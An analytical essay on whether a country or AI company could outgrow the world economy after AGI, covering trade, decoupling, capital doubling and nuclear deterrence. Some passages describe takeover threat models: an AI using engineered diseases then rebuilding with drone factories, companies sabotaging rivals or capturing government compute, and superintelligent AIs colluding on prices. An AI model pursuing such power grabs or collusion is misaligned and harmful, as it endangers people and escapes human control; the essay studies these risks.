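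### Which reasons to trade would remain?

The classic explanation for trade is comparative advantage, which means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose a year of work produces 10 machines or 10 tonnes of food in the leading country, and 1 machine or 5 tonnes of food in the follower. To make one more machine, the leader gives up one tonne of food and the follower gives up five.

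If the leader and the follower trade machines at two tonnes of food each, the leader can move one worker from farming to making machines, sell the 10 machines for 20 tonnes, and end up with 10 tonnes more food than before. The follower can move ten workers from making machines to farming, which gives it 50 more tonnes of food but 10 fewer machines. It can then buy 10 machines from the leader for 20 tonnes and still have 30 tonnes more food than before.

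These gains come from a difference in relative costs, and full automation might remove it. If the same AI runs the robots in both countries, a robot might produce 10 machines or 10 tonnes of food in either one. Making a machine then means giving up one tonne of food in both countries, so neither gains by trading. The same holds if the leader's AI is twice as good at everything. Trade would still be worthwhile if the leader's advantage were uneven, for instance if its AI were ten times as good at making machines but only twice as good at farming.

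Differences in land and minerals also make relative costs differ between economies. If the follower has better soil, so that each robot there grows 15 tonnes instead of 10, trade is worthwhile again. AI can't move a copper deposit, although it might find ways to use less copper.

Much of today's trade depends on specialised know-how. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* explains that Taiwanese chip factories consistently get many usable chips from each silicon wafer and belong to an industry of more than 300 companies covering every stage from design to testing. Copies of an AI with these skills could use them in any country, but the AI would first have to learn them, and the leader would still have to build the factories.

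Some goods are cheap because a few factories supply the whole world. In *The Global Microchip Conflict*, Harit and Budania (2026) trace Taiwan's dominance to the widening gap between the cost of designing chips and the cost of making them. If a chip factory costs $20 billion and sells 10 million chips worldwide, the factory cost per chip is $2,000. If it could sell only to a leader with half of world demand, that cost would be $4,000. Automation wouldn't remove this disadvantage, but growth would, because after one doubling the leader's home market would be as large as the world market had been.

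A fully automated leader would therefore need foreign minerals the longest, and it would need foreign factories until it had replaced them. Trade might also matter less and less to it. In the first example, the leader gains 10 tonnes of food by moving one worker. If it has 1,000 workers and the follower is too small to trade more than that, the gain is only 0.1% of the leader's output.

### What trade is worth in the long run

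Economists measure the gains from trade by asking how much real income a country would lose if all its trade stopped. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many different models of trade lead to the same formula:

Loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If ε is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of importing cuts imports by about 5% relative to domestic purchases. A country therefore loses little if it imports little or can easily replace what it imports.

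Imports made up 7% of total US spending in 2000. With a trade elasticity ε between 5 and 10, the formula implies that ending trade would reduce US real income by only 0.7% to 1.4%. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) calculates a loss of 1.7% for 2014, when the import share was about 8%. Belgium, which spends more than 30% of its total on imports, would lose 7.7%.

The simple formula treats the economy as a single industry. When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare separate the industries, the American loss rises to 4.4%, and to 8.3% when they also include intermediate goods, the parts and materials companies use to make other things. Losing imported parts makes domestic products more expensive too.

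An automated economy might depend on trade more than these figures suggest. Imports make up 24.5% of American spending on manufactured goods, but these goods are only 22% of total spending. An economy that mostly built robots and factories would buy far more manufactured goods. If it imported 24.5% of everything, the simple formula would give a loss of 5.5% instead of 1.7%.

AI could also reduce the gains from trade. Levchenko and Zhang find that the simple formula understates the gains most in countries whose productivity varies a lot between industries. If AI made each country about equally productive in every industry, the gains that the formula misses would shrink. Minerals would still matter, and the models behind the 4.4% and 8.3% estimates leave them out. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite other research finding that natural resources make trade much more valuable to countries that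 lack them, but that the effect is small for the United States.

Even a loss of 8.3% is small compared with the growth Davidson has in mind. An economy that doubled every year would make it up in six or seven weeks.

### What it costs to lose a supplier suddenly

These long-run estimates assume that workers and factories have already moved into making what the country used to import. When trade stops suddenly, buyers have few alternatives at first, so the losses are larger.

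The United States came close to giving up foreign trade in December 1807, when President Thomas Jefferson had Congress ban American ships from sailing to foreign ports. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, estimates that the embargo cost about 5% of national output, when exports and shipping earned about 13% of output. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year, and imported goods became about a third more expensive.

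Some American manufacturers, especially around Philadelphia, began making more of the goods that had come from abroad, such as glass and cloth. But nearly half of all imports were goods such as sugar, coffee and tea, which East Coast producers couldn't easily replace. An automated economy could likewise learn to make some of its imports, but it would have trouble replacing those that depend on geography.

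A more relevant case today is the loss of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking. Taiwan News reports that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's high-end chips. The table compares the long-run estimates with the embargo and with figures from Insurance Journal (2026) for the first year of a war over Taiwan. The war figures include disruption to shipping and financial markets as well as the loss of chips.

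| Event | Economy | Loss of output or income |
|---|---|---|
| All trade ends, simple formula | United States | 1.7% |
| All trade ends, with several industries and intermediate goods | United States | 8.3% |
| Embargo of 1807–09 | United States | 5% |
| War over Taiwan, first year | United States | 6.6% |
| War over Taiwan, first year | European Union | 10.9% |
| War over Taiwan, first year | China | 11% |
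| War over Taiwan, first year | South Korea | 23% |

So a war over one island could cost the United States almost as much in its first year as losing all its trade would in the long run.

Estimates of what losing Taiwan's chips alone would cost vary widely. Avril Haines, then US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that losing TSMC's output would cost the world $600 billion to $1 trillion a year for the first few years, according to Asia Financial. That is about 1% of world output or less. A confidential report for the American chip industry reportedly put the loss to the United States alone at 11% of its output, according to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*. The industry was seeking government subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

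The damage from a chip shortage would depend largely on how quickly other factories could make up for it. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* describes a Bloomberg Economics model in which nobody can replace or work around the missing chips. In that model, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60% in a blockade of Taiwan and by 85% in a war that also cuts off most South Korean chips.

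Losing the supply of new chips would be worse for a fully automated economy, because chips would take the place of workers. Chips already running would keep working, so output wouldn't collapse immediately. But if chips last three years, the economy would lose about a third of its AI workforce each year, when people had expected that workforce to double.

### Three paths for the leader

Forethought's essay describes three ways a leader with more than half of world output could deal with everyone else. If it trades freely, everyone grows quickly and the leader doesn't outgrow the others. If it suddenly stops trading, output falls on both sides and then recovers, after which the leader pulls ahead. If it decouples gradually, replacing foreign suppliers as it goes, its output never falls but grows more slowly than with free trade. Davidson considers gradual decoupling especially plausible.

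The table compares the paths over five years for a leader that starts with an output of 60 while the rest of the world produces 40. With open trade, both outputs double every year. If the two sides decouple, the leader's output doubles every 15 months and the rest of the world's every 24. The table assumes that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third, as Davidson suggests it might.

| Path | Leader's output after 5 years | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
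|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 1,920 | 1,280 | 60% |
| Sudden decoupling | 320 | 75 | 81% |
| Gradual decoupling | 960 | 226 | 81% |

Gradual decoupling leaves the leader with half the output it could have had, but the leader would reach the open-trade level only 15 months late. The table is too favourable to this path because it applies the slower growth rates from the start, when the rest of the world would actually keep buying the leader's technology for part of the five years.

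Davidson offers the threefold fall only as an illustration. It is far larger than any estimate in the previous table. With today's American import share, the simple formula would give a fall that large only if ε were about 0.08 instead of 5. But a threefold fall isn't absurd for an economy that depends on chips and suddenly can't make them.

He also assumes that both sides suffer equally. If the leader's output fell by two thirds, from 60 to 20, and the other countries' output fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. The war estimates are somewhat reassuring for the United States, since they show it losing a smaller share of output than its main trading partners. But the leader in AI might rely on chips more heavily than anyone else.

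### How quickly would growth repair the damage?

No government today would accept a threefold fall in output, but Davidson thinks one might after AGI, because growth could quickly make up the loss. If output doubled every week, a few weeks of slower growth would matter little compared with lasting economic dominance.

The table shows how long an economy would take to recover from a threefold fall at different growth rates. With exponential growth, it needs about 1.6 doublings. With hyperbolic growth, recovery takes longer, because an economy a third as large also grows at a third of the rate.

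| Time in which output would have doubled without the fall | Recovery if growth is exponential | Recovery if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 months | 4 years |
| 3 months | 5 months | 1 year |
| 1 month | 7 weeks | 4 months |
| 1 week | 11 days | 4 weeks |

To recover within weeks, the leader's economy would therefore have to double its output at least every month or so, which is highly speculative for physical industry. If output doubled once a year, the best-supported rate for an automated economy, the leader would be poorer than before for at least a year and a half.

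If output fell only because a few essential parts were missing, recovery could be faster than the table suggests, because the idle factories could restart as soon as the leader learned to make those parts. But learning to make them could take longer than general growth rates imply, as it might with ASML's factories.

The leader would do better to wait to decouple until its industry was growing very quickly, because decoupling would then set it back by less time. But the longer it traded openly, the more of its technology other countries would have.

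### The advantage of being able to leave

A leader that could do without trade might never have to stop trading, because the threat alone could get it a better deal. Suppose again that the leader produces 60 and everyone else produces 40. If talks fail, the leader's output drops to 20 and everyone else's to 13, and the other countries then keep falling further behind. Those countries might prefer a deal in which they give up, say, most new chip factories but keep their output of 40 and continue to grow. They would become richer, though their share of the world economy would shrink.

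The threat works only if the other countries believe it. Jefferson's embargo of 1807 was meant to make Britain stop seizing American ships and sailors. Irwin reports that Britain didn't change its policy, while opposition at home, particularly in New England, forced Congress to end the embargo after 14 months. The United States was not the dominant economy at the time, so the embargo is weak evidence of how much leverage a dominant one would have. But it does show that voters and merchants can defeat such a policy before it changes the other country's behavior.

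Davidson answers that people would already be living through unprecedented growth. If output had doubled in each of the past two years and then fell by two-thirds, it would still be a third higher than two years earlier. That might make the fall bearable, though people who had just lost two-thirds of their income would probably not compare it with what they earned two years earlier.

Gradual decoupling requires less sacrifice, but companies may still resist it. President Biden offered chipmakers billions of dollars to build factories in the United States, and President Trump threatened them with tariffs. According to Taiwan News, American technology companies have still largely resisted moving their supply away from Taiwan. Other countries can also use trade as a weapon. *As the Door Closes* finds that China's restrictions on rare earth exports changed prices by more than tariffs typically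 do, and that the effects spread to other industries.

### Why new industry might grow abroad

Trade also affects where people build the new factories. American AI would be most valuable when combined with foreign machines and workers, as in Davidson's example of AI directing German factories. He therefore expects most new industry to arise abroad even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

Suppose the United States produces 25 units of output, the rest of the world produces 75, and AI triples output wherever companies use it. If companies everywhere use it, world output rises to 300, and the United States still produces a quarter of it. But its share of world income also depends on how much foreign companies pay for its AI.

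| Policy | American share of world production | American income | American share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell AI abroad and keep none of the foreign gain | 25% | 75 | 25% |
| Sell AI abroad and keep half of the foreign gain | 25% | 150 | 50% |
| Sell AI abroad and keep all of the foreign gain | 25% | 225 | 75% |
| Don't sell AI abroad | 50% | 75 | 50% |

Refusing to sell doubles the United States' share of production but leaves it with half the income it would have had in the second row. This also works only if nobody else sells similar AI. If foreign factories can use Chinese AI instead, they still triple their output, and the United States ends up with a quarter of both production and income.

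How much of the gain American companies could keep would depend on competition between them. If several sold equally good AI, prices would fall and the owners of foreign factories would keep most of the gain. A single seller could charge much more. One reader of Davidson's essay doubted that several companies would compete hard, arguing that superintelligent AIs would be good at coordinating to keep prices high.

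Foreign governments could also tax the new industry. In the second row, if they took 30% of what their companies paid for American AI, the American share of world income would fall from 50% to 42.5%.

Kokotajlo agrees that production would arise abroad but doesn't think this would save other countries. He compares that production to the factories, mines and railways that Europeans built in Africa, America and India, often through peaceful trade. Most of the land and labour was outside Europe then too, yet Europeans came to dominate. Davidson calls the analogy chilling but still expects foreign governments to be able to tax the new industry.

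The comparison is strongest for countries that can't enforce their laws against the leader. A colony couldn't tax or seize a European mine if a European army protected it. Germany can do both to an American-owned factory today, and it would keep that power as long as it could resist American pressure.

Kokotajlo also thinks a leader could use trade to make itself independent. In his example, Israel gets superintelligent AI six months before anyone else. It sells drugs, software and films abroad and spends the income on minerals and other materials for its robot factories. Once those factories can supply their own needs, Israel no longer depends on its customers. So the leader might not need a large economy at the start, but six months would be enough only if industry could double very quickly.

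### Could ASML hold out?

Existing companies might demand a large share of the profits before helping the leader. Davidson and Kokotajlo debated this in 2025, using the fictional OpenBrain and the Dutch machine maker ASML as their example.

Davidson thought ASML could bargain hard with OpenBrain, even though OpenBrain would have the best AI, because ASML would have the machines, the technical knowledge and close to a monopoly. If OpenBrain offered too little, ASML could wait six months for the second-best AI company to catch up and work with that company instead. If many suppliers did this, they would get much of the new wealth, and OpenBrain might not outgrow anyone.

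Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI would find a way around ASML. It could steal the company's data, buy the company, or bribe employees to leave. It could also pay ASML's suppliers enormous sums to work for OpenBrain. He thought OpenBrain could then build its own machines in less than six months. He regarded ASML as close to the hardest case, since makers of robots and raw materials face more competition and would find it harder to unite against OpenBrain.

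Davidson agreed that ASML was an unusually hard case but thought many other chip suppliers had monopolies nearly as strong as TSMC's. He doubted hacking would work, because these companies already keep secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads. He also thought going to the suppliers would take OpenBrain many months, because ASML had built its factories from years of their output.

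ASML's bargaining power depends on whether OpenBrain could replace it before a rival catches up. If replacing ASML takes 12 months and the rival is six months behind, OpenBrain would lose its lead by refusing to pay. If the rival is three years behind, OpenBrain would have its own machines two years before ASML had another customer with comparable AI. Davidson therefore thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that OpenBrain might sabotage its rivals and delay their development of superintelligence by years.

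Governments could also make this decision for ASML. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has stopped the company from selling its most advanced machines to China. If OpenBrain's only close rival were Chinese, ASML might have no other buyer to wait for.

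## Could a single company do it, or only a state?

A leading AI company produces a tiny fraction of world output, while the United States and China each produce 15% to 25%. But a company can control its sales more easily than a country can, because its managers decide what to sell and to whom, and don't have to make thousands of other firms give up sales. In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson works out how a single company might outgrow the world. He considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

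### From a monopoly on AI to most of the world's factories

The company would begin by getting a monopoly on frontier AI. It would automate AI research before its rivals, and for a while its software would improve very quickly. To make this lead last, it could buy most of the world's AI chips, since investors would be eager to fund it and it could do more with each chip than its rivals. It could also lobby for regulations that hold its rivals back, or sabotage them with cyberattacks. By then AI would do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour.

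A company that led in AI would still own very few of the world's factories, mines and robots. To outgrow everyone else, it would need more physical capital than the rest of the world combined before another company caught up in AI. Davidson puts the rest of the world's capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to start with a small amount of capital that could build copies of itself.

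Davidson makes the generous assumption that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2^9), and the company succeeds. The table shows what happens with slower doubling.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion | Starting capital needed to get there in nine months |
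|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months | $0.8 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months | $18 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months | $50 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years | $240 trillion |

If the doubling time is two months instead of one, the company ends up with about a seventeenth of what it needs. The best-supported estimates for a fully automated economy are one to two years per doubling, which would leave the company far short of that.

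The target may be somewhat easier to reach than the table suggests. One participant in the 2025 discussion of the essay pointed out that growth could speed up. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, the company could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still succeed in nine months.

Another reader argued that a company with far better AI wouldn't need half of the world's capital, because it would get more out of each factory. But Davidson estimates that unlimited cognitive labour alone would raise output only about fourfold. If so, the company would need about a quarter of everyone else's capital to match their output, even if nobody else had comparable AI. Reaching that share takes two fewer doublings, but at three months per doubling it would still take 20 months.

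### When does the clock start?

Davidson originally asked how fast capital could double just after the company developed AGI, and he set the deadline at the moment the rest of the world developed AGI too. The rest of the world would still have more factories at that point, so it would build more machines than the company in the next doubling and learn more from making them. It would end up with better technology as well as more capital, and the company could then never overtake it.

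In the discussion, he decided that the date when rivals first develop AGI was the wrong deadline. By then, the company's AI may already be far better than AGI, and it might learn much more from each machine it builds. Rivals get similar AI only after the software intelligence explosion levels off. The company's software reaches some limit and stops improving, and its rivals reach the same limit a few months later.

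Suppose a company is six months ahead. It develops AGI in January, and its software levels off in December. On the original view, the company has until July, when its rivals develop AGI. On the revised view, it has until the following June, when their software levels off too. That gives it 17 months instead of six, and for the last six months it has the best AI anyone can make. It could also use the time to build several generations of robots.

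After trying a simple model of this, Davidson thought the most plausible version had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that could double in number every month by the end of the software explosion. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion takes 10.6 doublings. At a constant rate of one doubling a month, the company would need 10.6 months, which is longer than its lead. If its growth rate again doubled with every three doublings of capital, it would need only about four months. Davidson found the company route more plausible than before, but would still bet against it.

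Kokotajlo is more confident. He thinks a company could become independent through trade, like Israel in his earlier example. He also gives a 5% to 50% chance that superintelligent AIs could design and build something like self-copying nanobots in under three months. They would work out the theory first, then run only the most informative experiments in perhaps thousands of laboratories around the world. Davidson agrees that the chance is above 5%.

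Kokotajlo defends this by noting that nuclear weapons would once have sounded just as far-fetched. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later, after an enormous industrial effort. The example supports the claim that strange technologies can arrive, but it gives little evidence about whether they could arrive in three months.

An AI company would trade with foreign firms as readily as with domestic ones. Davidson therefore sees no reason why its home country would outgrow other countries, unless the company outgrows them by itself or the government steps in to keep the gains at home.

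### Would companies run by AI keep growing?

Companies today stop growing at some point, partly because large organisations are hard to run. Managers have to supervise employees who may hide mistakes or put their own careers first, and the costs of this rise faster than the number of staff. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AGI could remove most of this obstacle. If all the workers were copies of one AI that was loyal to the chief executive, they would share the same goals and could tell each other the truth.

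Mergers would then become more attractive. Suppose one company has a monopoly on chips and another on robots. Each robot needs one chip, which costs $20,000 to make, and the robots have no other costs. Customers would take 100,000 robots if they were free, and each $1,000 increase in price reduces sales by 1,000.

| | Chip price | Robot price | Robots sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
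| Two companies | $60,000 | $80,000 | 20,000 | $1.2 billion |
| One merged company | $20,000 (internal) | $60,000 | 40,000 | $1.6 billion |

The merged company earns $400 million more because it supplies its own chips at cost, and its customers pay less too. If the larger organisation lost $500 million to bureaucracy, the merger wouldn't be worthwhile. If copies of one AI ran the company, it might keep nearly all of the gain.

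Dai suggests that an economy might be most efficient if copies of one AI ran all of it. He thinks some countries might therefore nationalise all their industry, put it under a single AI, and out-compete countries that refused to do the same.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for AI that reliably serves particular people, but he worried more about governments that escape their voters' control than about companies. Laws already stop companies from gaining too much power, and he saw no strong reason to expect that to change.

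Dai replied that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient and countries compete with each other. If AI made giant companies more efficient, competition between countries would favour them. He also thought American law might not block a merger between monopolies in different industries, since they don't compete. But he granted that people would still fear concentrated power and press their governments to prevent it.

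However, economies of scale don't explain why one particular actor would win. If many companies and countries have similarly good AI, they can all reorganise in the same way. A later critic of Dai's argument concluded that economies of scale would lead to extreme concentration of power only if there were also a large gap in capability. The critic also suspected that an economy run by one AI would be less inventive than one with many specialised systems, and more vulnerable because a single flaw could affect every copy.

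That reply seems right about the balance between countries, except that a country that centralises could pull ahead of rivals that refuse to, even if everyone's AI is equally good. Within a country, larger economies of scale could leave fewer, bigger companies even if no company has better AI than the others.

### Winning without an economic majority

An actor might also take over without producing most of the world's output. Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could do this with one offensive capability that beats everyone's defences and enough practical skill to rebuild afterwards, even if it isn't vastly better than people at everything. In his example, an AI devastates human society with engineered diseases, then builds its own infrastructure using drone factories it bought legally.

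A small advantage might be enough if attack is easier than defence, because defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But Sotala also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that society usually wins because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. A lead in one kind of attack is therefore decisive only if a single success does overwhelming damage.

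The need to rebuild is a serious constraint, since an AI that relies on people to run its power stations would harm itself by destroying their society. It would weaken during a gradual takeoff. A reader of the post pointed out that progress makes infrastructure more automated, so an AI could manage more easily without people and would also have more systems to attack.

Sotala is describing an AI that acts for itself. A company run by people would find it harder to use a weapon like an engineered disease, because its own staff could be infected. Sotala notes that countries avoid using such weapons for the same reason. Cyberattacks are easier to aim at particular rivals, but disabling a rival's computers for a few weeks would fall far short of world domination.

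A company could also gain power by taking control of a larger institution. Kokotajlo expects that a leading company with superintelligent AI might persuade the government to combine all American computing power in one project to beat China. The fine print would put the leading company's managers in charge, or have its AI do most of the work. The company would in effect have seized its rivals' chips, though it would not legally be a seizure.

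If the leader had 30% of the country's AI computing power, such a merger would more than triple the amount it controlled and remove every domestic competitor, without any growth in factory capacity. But officials would have to agree to it, and Davidson thought one of his main disagreements with Kokotajlo might be about how good AI would become at persuasion and strategy. Kokotajlo answered that politics can move quickly even without AI. In 2025, for example, Elon Musk gained and lost great influence over the American government within months.

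The British East India Company is a precedent for a company conquering something far larger than itself. By the early 19th century it ruled much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men. It also had influence at home because many members of Parliament owned its shares. But it depended on Britain for its charter and, in 1773, for a rescue loan. Parliament used this dependence to bring the company gradually under government control, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. An AI company would similarly depend on its home country for land, electricity and legal protection, at least until it could defend its own factories.

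### What governments and investors could do

A company couldn't hide trillions of dollars' worth of new factories the way it could hide an advance in software. Davidson expects a government to have strong reasons to intervene, because the company could convert its industry into military power. He imagines the company lobbying hard, fighting in court and trying to make the government depend on its services.

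Taxes could greatly slow the company because their effect compounds. If the government took 30% of everything the company's factories built in the example with monthly doubling, the company would finish the nine months with $79 trillion instead of $512 trillion. An ordinary tax on profits would slow it much less, because companies can usually deduct what they spend on equipment. The company might also have overtaken everyone else before its first full year's tax was due.

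Antitrust cases are usually too slow to stop a company that is growing very fast. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025, without breaking the company up. If a company's capital doubled every month, it would have doubled about 59 times between the lawsuit and the remedies. Governments review large mergers before they happen, so they could more easily stop an AI company from buying its suppliers or rivals, but merger review wouldn't stop it from building its own factories.

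Investors have the most influence at the beginning, when the company needs their money. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that valuation, it would have to sell about 15% of itself to raise Davidson's $250 billion, and about 42% to raise $1 trillion. New shareholders with stakes that large could insist that the company sell its best AI or pay out its profits. But if they believed the company was about to outgrow the world, they would do better to let it reinvest.

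A government could take the company over. According to *summary of situational awareness the decade ahead*, a widely read series of essays forecast that the United States would nationalise AGI research, partly to prevent private actors from becoming the most powerful in the world. That hasn't happened, though some people want it to. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it.

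The American government has so far shown more interest in owning shares. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and received no seat on the board. In June 2026, President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading company give the government a 5% stake.

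Small stakes like these would give the public a share of the gains but little control. If the government owned 5% of Davidson's hypothetical company after nine months, its share of the capital would be worth about $26 trillion, but the other owners could still outvote it.

The government has also begun to supervise the companies more closely. In late September 2026, several of them signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that doubled every month would grow about 16-fold in those 120 days.

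The Justice Department followed in November with a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. But according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is also meant to protect American leadership in AI and promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its stated targets are foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law, and a company could become dominant without breaking the law.

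The administration's attitude makes early intervention less likely. CoinGape reports that Trump rejected calls to slow AI development and pointed to competition with China, saying "Whoever wins AI wins." A company could use the same argument to ask for its rivals' chips. But this attitude may not last. In *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Engadget expects newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress to start investigating the companies.

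The American government could almost certainly stop any AI company today, since it has an army. It is much less certain that it would act in time, because the company would look like a national success for most of its rise. Nationalising the company would make other countries no safer, because the AI and the factories would then belong to a state. Even Christiano, who doubts that a small project could take over the world, accepts that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

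## Could rivals stop the leader in time?

In a gradual takeoff, countries would probably have months or years to notice that a rival was pulling ahead. They could use that time to protect their nuclear weapons, join forces, cut off the leader's supplies, sabotage its AI projects or negotiate a slower pace. Most of these responses work best while the leader is only slightly ahead, which is also when its rivals are least sure that they need to act.

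### What nuclear weapons protect

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that even an enormous lead in AI would let one state dominate its nuclear-armed rivals. Their argument, given in an interview with 80,000 Hours, rests on the secure second strike, which is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one.

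Before nuclear weapons, a state usually needed a large population and an advanced economy to hold off a powerful enemy. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack needs only enough surviving warheads to destroy some of the enemy's cities. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. Yet the United States can't force Russia or North Korea to give way on anything their governments consider vital. In Winter-Levy's view, the outcome of such disputes depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war.

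Nuclear deterrence is a serious objection to the idea that a country could gain a decisive advantage just by outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson, whose essay left it out, agreed with Winter-Levy that this was an oversight.

But deterrence protects only some countries, and only from some threats. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest have to rely on a nuclear-armed ally or do without. Deterrence also works better against an invasion or an ultimatum than against economic growth. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war because a rival keeps opening robot factories. A leader might therefore outgrow a nuclear-armed rival without doing anything that the rival would risk destruction to prevent.

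### Why a disarming strike is so hard

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before it uses them, disrupt the systems that carry its launch orders, or shoot down its missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play submarine recordings underwater. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic.

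Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI could search satellite images much faster than human analysts, which would shrink the area an attacker had to bomb. But a country can respond without advanced AI by hiding its trucks under netting, building decoys or driving the trucks faster.

Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, its chance of missing each target would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,000. Real failures probably wouldn't be independent, since one good decoy could fool the sensors everywhere. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike on the real targets, so it would have trouble knowing how reliable its methods were.

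An attacker also can't test malware on a rival's nuclear command network without appearing to start a war. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch missiles if its leadership was dead.

An attacker with missile defence would not need a perfect first strike. The table shows how many warheads would land, on average, if the defender started with 300.

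| Share destroyed before launch | Share of the rest shot down | Warheads that land |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 30 |
| 90% | 90% | 3 |
| 99% | None | 3 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 |

In the last row, the attacker has about a one-in-four chance of being hit at least once. Two imperfect methods together can do nearly as well as one almost perfect method. But shooting down 90% of a large salvo is far beyond any existing system. Interceptors would have less than half an hour to stop missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. If one submarine with 200 warheads escaped, 20 would get through even a defence that stopped 90%.

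Nuclear strategists disagree about whether such odds would tempt anyone. Many academics think losing a few cities would be so terrible that saving more of the others would make little difference. American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as important. If a leader took the second view, AI could make its threats more believable well before AI allowed it to disarm a rival completely.

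### Could a large enough lead remove the second strike?

Davidson replied to Winter-Levy that a country with a massive economic lead would also gain a massive technological lead, which would probably let it eventually remove its rivals' second-strike capability. He admitted that this was speculative. Another participant suggested that a leader might move most of its industry into space within about 50 years, so that a nuclear attack on its territory would no longer cripple it.

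*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how a lead in AI might let a country take away its rival's second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, by the mid-2030s. Pimpale thinks countries have kept this ability because taking it away costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. But AI could do much of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military hardware expensive. If the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could afford to keep adding interceptors instead.

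Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut costs about tenfold, but this example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, and even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from cheaper production and components. Some components could get cheaper, such as satellite instruments that sell for over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

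A much larger economy could also win an arms race even if each interceptor costs more than each missile. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's. The yearly cost would be more than five times North Korea's annual output, but only about 0.6% of America's. So a thousandfold economic lead might be enough to buy protection from a small arsenal.

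The American economy would have to double about six more times relative to Russia's to be 1,000 times as large, and Russia's arsenal is far bigger than North Korea's. If American output doubled every year and Russia's stood still, those doublings would take about six years. On the economic route, a rival would therefore have years to add missiles, submarines and decoys, unless industry grows much faster than the best-supported estimates suggest.

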